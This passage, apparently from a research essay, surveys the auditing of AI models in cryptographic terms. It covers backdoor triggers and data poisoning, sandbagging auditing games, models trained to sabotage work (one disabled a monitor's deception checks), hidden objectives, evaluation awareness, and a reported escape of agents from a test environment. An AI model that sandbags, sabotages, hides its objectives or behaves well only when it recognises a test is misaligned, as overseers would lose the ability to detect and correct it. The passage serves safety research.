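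As long as f stays secret, its secrecy is the auditor's main obstacle. If the number of queries is limited, a long random password stored in the model would stop the same auditor just as well, even one with unlimited computing power. Computation becomes the main obstacle if the model stores only a one-way hash of the password. An auditor who read the code could then see the check and test any guess but could not feasibly find the password, whereas an auditor with unlimited computing power could try every possible password.

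| Result | What the auditor has too little of | Secret the auditor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Godinot and colleagues, model replaced after the audit | Answers | None |
| Srivastava, random test queries | Relevant samples | None |
| Srivastava, chosen queries | Queries | Where the triggers are |
| Srivastava, trapdoor | Computation, as the theorem is framed | The function and its key |

Only the trapdoor result inverts the usual cryptographic roles. One-way functions normally protect a defender's secret from an attacker with limited computing power, but in this result they protect the unsafe model's secret from the auditor. The bound for random test queries would hold even if everyone were honest and the auditor had unlimited computing power. The provider in the replacement result is hostile, but it benefits from moving last and doesn't need more computing power than the auditor.

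The trapdoor also requires someone to attach the right π to each input when the model is used. A provider that runs the model on its own servers could do this, but it would be simpler to tell the model whether a query comes from the auditor. The construction is more useful to a provider that has to hand over a fixed model or prove which model it is running.

### What a cryptographic certificate should guarantee

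Cryptography can also help the auditor. A provider can publish a commitment to its model, which hides the model but prevents the provider from changing it. The provider can then give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the committed model has some property without revealing anything else about it. But a valid proof that a model did well on an audit dataset does not show that it will do well afterwards, because a provider who knew the dataset in advance could have prepared the model for those cases alone.

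Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) set out a stronger definition in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. It concerns the whole distribution from which the audit cases come, and has four conditions:

- Completeness: an honest provider whose model has the property passes, except with a small probability.
- Binding: no provider with limited computing power can change the model after committing to it.
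- Zero knowledge: the audit reveals nothing about the model except that it has the property.
- Relaxed knowledge soundness: if the committed model lacks even a slightly weaker version of the property, the provider fails with high probability, whatever it does. To make this precise, the definition requires an efficient procedure that could extract the committed model from any provider able to pass.

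The weaker version is necessary because a finite sample cannot separate a model that just meets the standard from one that just misses it.

Luck and colleagues prove that a simple protocol meets the definition. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws n fresh cases at random, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on those cases. In an accuracy test, the model passes if its error rate on the sample is at most t + a, where t is the highest acceptable error rate and a is the margin. A model with a true error rate of at most t then fails with probability at most 2e^(−2na²), and the same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2a passes.

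With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, both probabilities are below 0.1%. If the standard is 5%, the auditor accepts a sample rate of up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin takes 40,000 cases, and the proof then requires more computation.

Because the provider commits first, the auditor has the last move. The commitment also removes the difficulty with high-capacity models, because it leaves only one possible model and therefore a μ-diameter of zero. The same 10,000 cases are enough for a model of any size. The commitment's binding property depends on the provider's limited computing power, so the computational assumption now protects the auditor.

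The commitment protects users only if the provider also proves that each answer came from the committed model, since otherwise it could serve a different one. The certified error rate also holds only for the auditor's distribution of inputs. If one in 10,000 of those inputs is a trigger, a model that is wrong on every trigger adds only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate and passes easily. If half the inputs in actual use were triggers, the same model would be wrong at least half the time.

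Privacy certificates are harder to repair. They typically prove that the provider followed a privacy-protecting training procedure, but the provider chooses the training data and can weaken the protection by including some people's records many times. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, but leave an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

### Questions the provider cannot foresee

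An auditor without such proofs can check whether the provider's answers are ones a plausible model would give, for example by comparing them with labelled data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this fails if the provider knows the auditor's standard of plausibility, because the provider can then submit answers that are both fair and plausible, if any exist. They therefore recommend that auditors collect their own labelled data and keep it private.

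The 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues instead hides which cases the auditor checks. The provider and the auditor agree on a long list of cases, and the provider commits to an answer for each. The auditor then reads a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, which lets someone look up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The encryption relies on the plain version of learning with errors, which the November attack on structured lattices does not affect. A provider with limited computing power cannot distinguish the auditor's selection from any other, which puts the auditor back in the position of the defender in cryptography.

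The auditor also includes k "canaries", cases whose true answers it already knows, for instance from the provider's public service. If the provider changes a fraction r of its answers, and fails to recognise a canary with probability q, the auditor catches it with probability

1 − (1 − qr)ᵏ

For the lender who changed two of 400 answers, 50 canaries with q = 0.8 give only an 18% chance of detection.

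Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect of their protocol on real datasets for a provider that wants to hide half of its parity gap. On the reoffending data, with race as the protected attribute, the provider must change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 under the protocol. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset with a tiny gap and a small minority group, the chance rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

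The improvement comes from the provider's caution. The provider does not know which cases the auditor will read, so it erases the whole gap to be safe, which doubles the fraction of answers it changes. A provider willing to fail about half the time could skip this safety margin, and the canaries would then catch it no more often than in an ordinary audit.

### Records of real use

Auditors can compare audit answers with the answers users receive to address both kinds of deception described above: false answers during the audit and a change of model after it. This comparison also addresses the shortage of relevant samples. In the thesis *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot describes asking users for their data as the easiest case for an auditor, but notes that, for privacy and computational reasons, auditors query or scrape the service instead.

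By Hoeffding's inequality, records of 738 randomly chosen cases from real use are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however rare triggers were in the tests. Volunteers' records would be a weaker basis for the estimate, because volunteers may not be typical. Srivastava also considers an auditor who looks inside the model with a probe that recognises triggers. For a probe that is right 95% of the time, the corresponding bound is about 49,000 samples from real use and as many from tests. So if the records show the harm, they help the auditor more than the probe does. The probe could still be useful for harms that users do not notice.

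If the law required the provider to log its answers, auditors would have a complete list to sample from. But the provider would write the log, so auditors would have to check some entries against users' own copies.

Development logs would address a different problem. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a model's parameters by hand from training many models and choosing the most convenient one. Auditors with the code and training data can detect the editing. Even retraining the chosen model would not reveal the selection, because the provider did train it as described. The developer who kept loans out of the south had the same kind of freedom. If the provider has to register its search plan in advance, auditors with the code and data can check whether the model came from it.

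### Deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to inspect a model's weights and internal activity, fine-tune it, and read documents about its development. A provider could protect its trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis but not copy the weights. This access would also make it harder for the provider to falsify both the internal data and the answers.

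How much access helps depends on what the auditor is testing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and size. For estimating parity gaps, data and size mattered more than access. Access was decisive for detecting manipulation, in which a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the layers closest to the input helped most. The manipulation tests used 1,500 small classifiers, so this result may not carry over to large models. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer brought most of the benefit.

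Deeper access would not make up for missing samples of real use, and it might not reveal a trigger that the model stores only as a hash. Auditors often get much less access anyway. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

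## Audits of language models with a hidden trigger or objective

An auditor who has a model's weights may still be unable to find a trigger that the model stores only as a hash. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some models hidden behaviour that no efficient inspector can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under similar assumptions that filters with less computing power than the language model they guard cannot always separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

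In both proofs, somebody designs the model to defeat the inspector. Developers of language models usually have less control. The designer of Dual EC could write in any constant, but a trainer who works only through examples can't hide a rule unless the model learns it.

### Planting a rule through training data

Attackers usually plant a trigger in a language model by poisoning its training data. The attacker chooses a rule V that marks some inputs as triggers, then adds examples that pair triggers with harmful answers and all other inputs with normal ones. If V covers very many inputs, blocking known triggers one at a time achieves little because the attacker can always produce another, so the defender needs to find V itself. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) asks whether an attacker can plant a rule that a defender with full access to the weights cannot feasibly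 recover.

The proof that this is impossible takes only a few lines. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, each consisting of an input x and the value V(x), which is 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise. Let Train be the training procedure, which the defender knows. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through these labels. The attack succeeds if the trained model misses at most a small fraction ε₁ of triggers and gives the harmful answer on at most a small fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Now define a function h:

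h(x) = 1 if the model Train(S) gives the harmful answer to x, and 0 otherwise

To compute h, one takes labelled examples of V, trains on them and predicts V for new inputs. That is what a learning algorithm does, so the attacker's training procedure is itself a learning algorithm for V. The probability that h is wrong about a random input is at most

ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0]

For example, if 20% of inputs are triggers, and the model misses 10% of them and misfires on 2% of other inputs, h is wrong on 3.6% of inputs.

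A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. So if no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it. A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is supplied with the input, a defender with full access can read it. If it is stored in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, and the proof still applies. The same reasoning holds when the attacker poisons preference data, which developers use to teach a model which of two answers people like better.

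In cryptography, a secret lets its holder easily do something that is infeasible for everyone else. Poisoning removes this asymmetry because the network has to learn the attacker's rule from the poisoned data, and a defender can learn the rule from any data that is sufficient for the network.

### Experiments on four models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. To decide whether a list was a trigger, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, took the remainder after division by 1,024 and checked whether it was at least 512.

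In the easy version of the rule, one secret position had a weight of 1 and the others had a weight of 0, so the rule only checked whether a single number was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them is a small instance of learning with rounding, which is closely related to the learning with errors problem in lattice cryptography.

The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, using the same number of labelled lists, to answer yes or no to whether a list was a trigger. Half of all lists were triggers, so guessing is 50% accurate. The ranges below cover the four models.

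| Rule and number of triggers in training | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| Easy, 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| Easy, 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard, 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker kept the weights secret in both versions, but secrecy protected the rule only in the version where the attack also failed. On the hard rule, the attacked models were right on 82–87% of their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning anything that worked on new ones. The hard rule has only 16 numbers, so a determined cryptographer could break it. But the attacker has to use fine-tuning, and the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning cannot learn the rule from 10,000 triggers.

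In a second experiment, Kaneko made the rule more complex by requiring a message to contain all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. For every k, their median requirements were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. Three published attacks, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or a statistical pattern of words, gave similar results. On these attacks, the attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was between 80% and 88%.

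### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only rules that enter through labels. An attacker can also edit the weights directly, tamper with the random choices made during training, or select training inputs to fit a secret key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels. A developer that trains its own model controls all these channels, so the theorem is more useful to a developer guarding against poisoned data from outsiders than to a regulator guarding against the developer.

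The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get. In the experiment with k strings, Kaneko tested a defender who had no labelled examples. An existing search tool proposed likely triggers, and the attacked model's replies supplied the labels. This worked as well as true labels for rules with one or two strings, but took about three times as many examples for rules with three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The tool searched for inputs that produced one particular hostile reply, but a real auditor may not know what the harmful behaviour is and so could not set up this search.

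Recovering a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that one exists. A defender with a thousand labelled triggers already knows that something is wrong with the model, but an auditor who receives a model that behaves well has no triggers to label. Kaneko's theorem does not provide a way to find the first one.

For the argument from reversed roles, this means that an auditor with the right examples can recover a defect that entered through labelled data, using a feasible amount of computation. The auditor may still lack those examples, as when a self-driving car's tests include no snow. The argument also assumes that training would find a model that fools the auditor. In the experiments, fine-tuning did not find the hard rule even when the attacker supplied thousands of correct labels, so training seems unlikely to arrive at a cryptographically protected defect by accident, though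 the theorem does not formally cover defects that nobody planted.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

An auditor who cannot find a trigger may still be able to disable it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model from an outside company to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time, but it always clears the returns of people on the company's secret list.

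The method comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeps only the remainder after division by 1,000, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants to know 20 + 30 does not ask for it directly, but picks a random number, such as 700, and proceeds as follows:

1. Ask for 20 + 700, which is 720.
2. Ask for 30 − 700, which is −670, or 330 after adding 1,000.
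3. Ask for 720 + 330, which is 1,050, or 50 after subtracting 1,000.

Each answer has about an 85% chance of being correct, so all three are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time. Someone who tampered specifically with the answer to 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks that question.

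A similar trick works for prediction models if the true answers have a suitable form. Suppose house prices depend on 100 features in a nearly linear way, and a suspect model is accurate for most houses. To price one house without relying on the model's answer for it, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with that house and asks the model about those instead. If the first point is 10 units away and priced at $270,000, and the second is 15 units away and priced at $280,000, then the price changes by $2,000 per unit and the estimate for the house is $250,000. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

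The defender has to choose the points so that each one, on its own, looks like a random draw from the whole population. Averaging over nearby points, a common defence against small changes to an input, would fail here because an attacker who targets one house can corrupt the model's answers for all similar houses with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. But the attacker cannot corrupt the answers for a large share of the population without making the model visibly inaccurate.

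The number of queries does not grow with the number of features, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of labelled examples at least proportional to the number of features. But extending a line magnifies errors. To guarantee an error of at most $1,000 with 100 features, the basic method needs a suspect model that is accurate to within $1,000/(20 × 100), or 50 cents, for most houses. A refined version magnifies errors somewhat less, but requires the noise in real prices to be harmless.

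Goldwasser and colleagues define cleaning as successful if the cleaned predictions are nearly the same as those of a reference model that the defender specifies independently of the supplier, such as one from an honest training run. This definition applies whether or not the original model had a backdoor, and meeting it leaves the supplier's hidden choices with almost no influence on the result. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest random sample, but generally has to assume that the true answers have a form the proofs cover. They must be close to linear functions, polynomials or certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Nobody has identified a comparable form for good answers to open-ended requests, so the proofs do not yet protect users of language models.

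### When mitigation works and detection fails

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a related threat in which the trainer is honest and an attacker sends inputs designed to make the model fail. A defender using detection must flag every input that the model would get wrong, while one using mitigation may either flag such an input or answer it correctly. Both must leave ordinary inputs alone.

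For classification, where every input has one right answer, a defender who can either detect inputs that cause wrong answers or mitigate their effect can do both. A defender with a working mitigation procedure can flag any input for which the procedure's answer differs from the model's. This method fails for tasks such as writing text, because two good answers to the same request usually differ.

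Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this second kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to one input is a harder input. An attacker feeds the model's answers back into it until it fails, then encrypts the input that caused the failure so that no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary encrypted input. The defender can still mitigate the attack by answering with a slightly stronger model. If the original training used a million examples, this takes about a thousand fresh ones, ignoring constants. Even a far larger sample would not make detection possible.

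The proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions, and real requests to a language model do not divide so neatly into levels. It still shows that an auditor with no advantage in the guessing game can sometimes prevent the harm. The equivalence for classification does not contradict the tax example, because the trainer is the attacker in that example, and Gluch and Goldwasser do not cover that case. A tax authority with a cleaned model might notice that it and the supplier's model give different answers for a particular return, but only after someone on the secret list had filed one.

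### The first auditing games

Researchers measure how well real auditors do by planting a problem in a model and asking colleagues who do not know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed these auditing games as a way to test auditing methods against a known answer. Later work at Anthropic, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, notes that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, that they differ in skill, and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. One team's success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how often auditors in general would succeed.

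AISI ran a harder game on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on capability tests. A model that sandbags on tests of dangerous skills might be released with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, scoring at least 10 percentage points lower on some test than they did when the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were normal. The red team also gave some of the models harmless odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make normal models look suspicious. Anthropic's 2025 game had no such decoys.

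A blue team of similar size received the weights and test results, but not the passwords or any information about the training. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned to each model.

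| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, with an odd habit | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small public model in disguise | 95% | 95% |

If we count a probability above 50% as an accusation, the blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase it accused half the sandbaggers and all the sound models, so its advantage in the guessing game was 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Five models are far too few to estimate an advantage, and the rules rewarded extreme answers, but the causes of the mistakes are fairly clear.

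The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference, with inactive layers added to make it look larger. Because the blue team expected a larger model to perform better, it mistook Yew's ordinary failures for sandbagging.

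Looking inside the models helped a little. The blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave clearly raised readings on Cedar, which was correct. They also responded to double negatives, as the red team had expected, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their readings.

Training helped much more. The blue team took a single correct worked answer from a stronger model and fine-tuned the suspect model on it. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging, which revealed the sandbagging. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have convinced the blue team that Oak was sandbagging. But models that weren't sandbagging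 sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, which kept the team suspicious of it.

Removing the sandbagging was therefore easier than identifying the sandbaggers. Training on one worked answer from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbaggers, and the extra gains in sound models matter only to someone trying to tell them from sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging without first detecting it. This is the hand-washing approach in practice, though without a proof. The defender needs a correct example from the right task, a requirement similar to that of Kaneko's theorem. Training on other tasks often restored Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but did not work against selective sandbagging like Oak's. A model that underperformed for reasons of its own might also resist such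 training better than one with a password.

The red team won because it had a secret, chose the tests, and designed its models with the likely detection methods in mind, not because its models were too powerful for the blue team. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the blue team could use a stronger model, Claude Opus, to write its worked answers. In an earlier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and made no false accusations, with just 40 person-hours. The red team's effort, rather than any change in who had more computation, explains the difference between the two results.

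### Human auditors and automated ones

Two studies in early 2026 tested automated auditors. The first, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), examined a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and included two benign models for comparison. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur got it running again by disabling the parts that checked for deception. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide from auditors.

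An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations per model from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

The agent's overall report and average scores by themselves exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, but the averages hid it. For example, if 21 of 2,100 conversations score 9 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.07. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The task was difficult partly because even the sound models in this game misbehaved more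 than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

The results are very different from those of AISI's game, but the two games differ in too many ways to attribute this to the auditor alone. The saboteurs acted openly, and the sound models had no decoy habits. The human auditor's contribution is clearer because the agent and the human worked from the same conversations. An audit can fail even when the auditor already has the evidence, which no theorem about indistinguishability would predict.

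The second study provides the statistics that games with human players lack. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3. They trained each behaviour into the models using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

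With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Three other techniques gave it more ways to prompt the model, such as writing the start of the model's answer. They made almost no difference on their own, but success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts for them. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity were less effective. They helped somewhat with models trained on documents and the milder method, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. A tool meant to push the model towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

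Tools also differed in which behaviours they revealed. Summaries from a separate auditing agent, whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, slightly lowered the investigator's overall success. For models that defer too readily to users, however, the summaries raised the number of correct identifications from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37. Using several tools should therefore cover more kinds of defect than using only the one with the best average.

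How a model was trained to have the behaviour mattered more than which tool the auditor used. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, regardless of how they had been trained not to confess. It gave little benefit on models trained on demonstrations when the stronger method was used to train them not to confess. A malicious trainer would presumably choose that combination, so the average over all 56 models is a poor guide to how an auditor would do against such a trainer.

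These percentages also don't measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a sound model, because every model in the set has a planted behaviour. AISI's blue team easily became suspicious but struggled to suspect the right models. An auditor with ten guesses per model would probably have the same difficulty.

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need deeper access than queries alone. The games support giving auditors the right to fine-tune, because fine-tuning changed the blue team's mind about Cedar. They give weaker support for the right to inspect internal activity, because today's auditors often cannot draw correct conclusions from what they see there. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool may produce accurate evidence and still not help the investigator, which may use the tool too little, fail to separate signal from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from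 the evidence.

### How long current methods will last

In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues studied how these methods may hold up as models improve. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

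UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, reports that existing techniques largely work for today's systems, partly because models write out much of their reasoning in readable text and have a limited ability to recognise and game tests. No theorem or design requirement guarantees either property. A new architecture could move the reasoning into internal states that nobody can read, and the experts disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant. The study lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Developers do not routinely track many of the properties involved, so some of the decline could go unnoticed.

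In a post introducing the study, Taylor (2026) describes present oversight as decent overall but says that defects the model itself is unaware of, such as isolated backdoors and those in the most difficult models from the sandbagging game, are usually much harder to catch. A model that reasons its way to sabotage may leave a record in its written reasoning, but if it responds to a password by reflex, there is no reasoning to record. The study describes methods that examine internal activity as a promising fallback that is not yet mature enough to replace the methods that may stop working.

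The ratings in *Loss of Oversight* are expert judgements, not measurements, and apply only to the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. They still suggest that an auditor who can no longer read a model's reasoning has no method of similar quality ready to replace it, whereas a cryptographer who loses confidence in one hardness assumption can often switch to a system based on another.

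### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they would not be good at doing serious harm unnoticed. Later claims concern how likely the models are to have unknown misalignment, and whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the damage. One limitation Anthropic lists is that the covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

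On 20 October, the evaluation group METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

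On this assessment, the roles of model and auditor are only partly reversed. The argument from reversed roles implies that auditors cannot tell with confidence whether a leading model is misaligned, which is already the case. It also implies that the model, or someone behind it, can exploit this weakness, but Jurkovic and colleagues think that ability is still limited. Models are not yet stronger than their auditors in this respect, which matters most, even if they outperform them at many other tasks.

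Safety then depends on a limit on what the model can do, much as encryption depends on a limit on what an attacker can compute. But cryptographers can publish a hard problem and let everyone attack it for years before relying on it, whereas a developer has to estimate a new model's limits within weeks or months, using tests on which the model might underperform. AISI's blue team had 160 person-hours to examine five models, and the only one it declared fit for deployment was a sandbagger. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers before testing it would make the estimate more reliable, at least for skills the developer knows how to demonstrate.

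In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

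## Simulated tests that a model can tell from real use

Many conversations in such audits are simulated. An auditor testing whether a model would sabotage its employer's work cannot wait for a real opportunity, so a second AI model invents the employer, the files and the task, and plays everyone the tested model deals with. The results are informative only if the tested model behaves in the simulation as it would in real use. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, could behave well only when it recognises a test.

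In the guessing game, the auditor now builds the generator, which is the simulated deployment, and the model is the distinguisher. The auditor knows the secret, which is whether a given conversation is a test, and benefits if the model mistakes the simulation for real use. As in ordinary cryptography, the defender, here the auditor, designs the system. But a cryptographer relies on a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, while the auditor has no guarantee that the model is too weak to spot a simulation. In some of the experiments below, Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulates the world for the more capable Claude Opus 4.8.

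The auditor's task is easier than the cryptographer's in one respect. The auditor has to fool only one distinguisher, the model being tested, rather than every feasible attacker, and can query copies of that model beforehand.

### What a perfect simulation would guarantee

If a model misbehaves only in real use, its misbehaviour can be used to tell real use from tests. For example, if it sabotages 5% of its real tasks and no simulated ones, a distinguisher that runs the model and checks for sabotage has an advantage of 0.05. So if no distinguisher with roughly the model's computing power has an advantage above ε, the model's rates of sabotage in tests and in real use can differ by at most ε.

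An ε of 0.01 would rule out the model in this example, but not one that sabotages one in 10,000 real tasks and no simulated ones. That rate could still be far too high if each act did great damage, so an auditor who worries about rare catastrophes needs something close to the cryptographer's standard.

Dangerous situations are also much more common in tests than in real use, and a model may take the danger as a sign of a test. The guarantee then requires comparing tests with equally dangerous real situations, and few records of those exist.

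### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell from a transcript whether it came from a test. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The real-use transcripts came mostly from public collections of chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five closed questions about it, such as whether the person asking seemed to already know what a good answer would look like. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

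Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83, Google's from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.87, and Anthropic's from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The Anthropic comparison mixes age with size, since Haiku is a small model and Opus a large one.

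If a model sees one transcript of each kind and has to say which is the test, an AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to an advantage of 2 × 0.89 − 1, or 0.78. If it sees only one transcript, its best advantage could be lower, but the geometry of the ROC curve implies that it is at least 1 − √(2 × 0.11), or about 0.53. For the weakest models, the advantage is 0.52 with two transcripts and at least 0.31 with one.

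EvalDetectBench corrects two biases in earlier measurements, one of which comes from the choice of questions. An earlier benchmark picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. This can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the total rise in AUROC from OpenAI's oldest model in the study to its newest. Li and colleagues instead choose the best questions for each model by comparing all sets of up to five from a pool of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts.

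The other bias comes from which model took part in the real conversations. When six models judged one another's transcripts, all six rated those of Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model in the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have accounted for none. A correction rescales the scores of each group of real transcripts and blends a tenth of the result into the original score. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 has not been corrected for this bias, so small differences between models mean little.

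Li and colleagues assume that the models answer honestly, and say that neither they nor anyone before them has tested this. A model could hide its ability by answering some questions wrongly, which would make its AUROC too low. On the other hand, a judge that reads a whole transcript and gets a direct question has an easier task than a model in the middle of a job with no instruction to look for signs of a test.

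### Making simulations more realistic

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways to make tests harder to recognise. They worked with Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model follows a short instruction on what to test and simulates the surroundings of the target, the model under test, for up to 30 turns. Their first technique, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it:

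1. The auditor drafts an action, such as a user's message or the output of a program.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation with the draft and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
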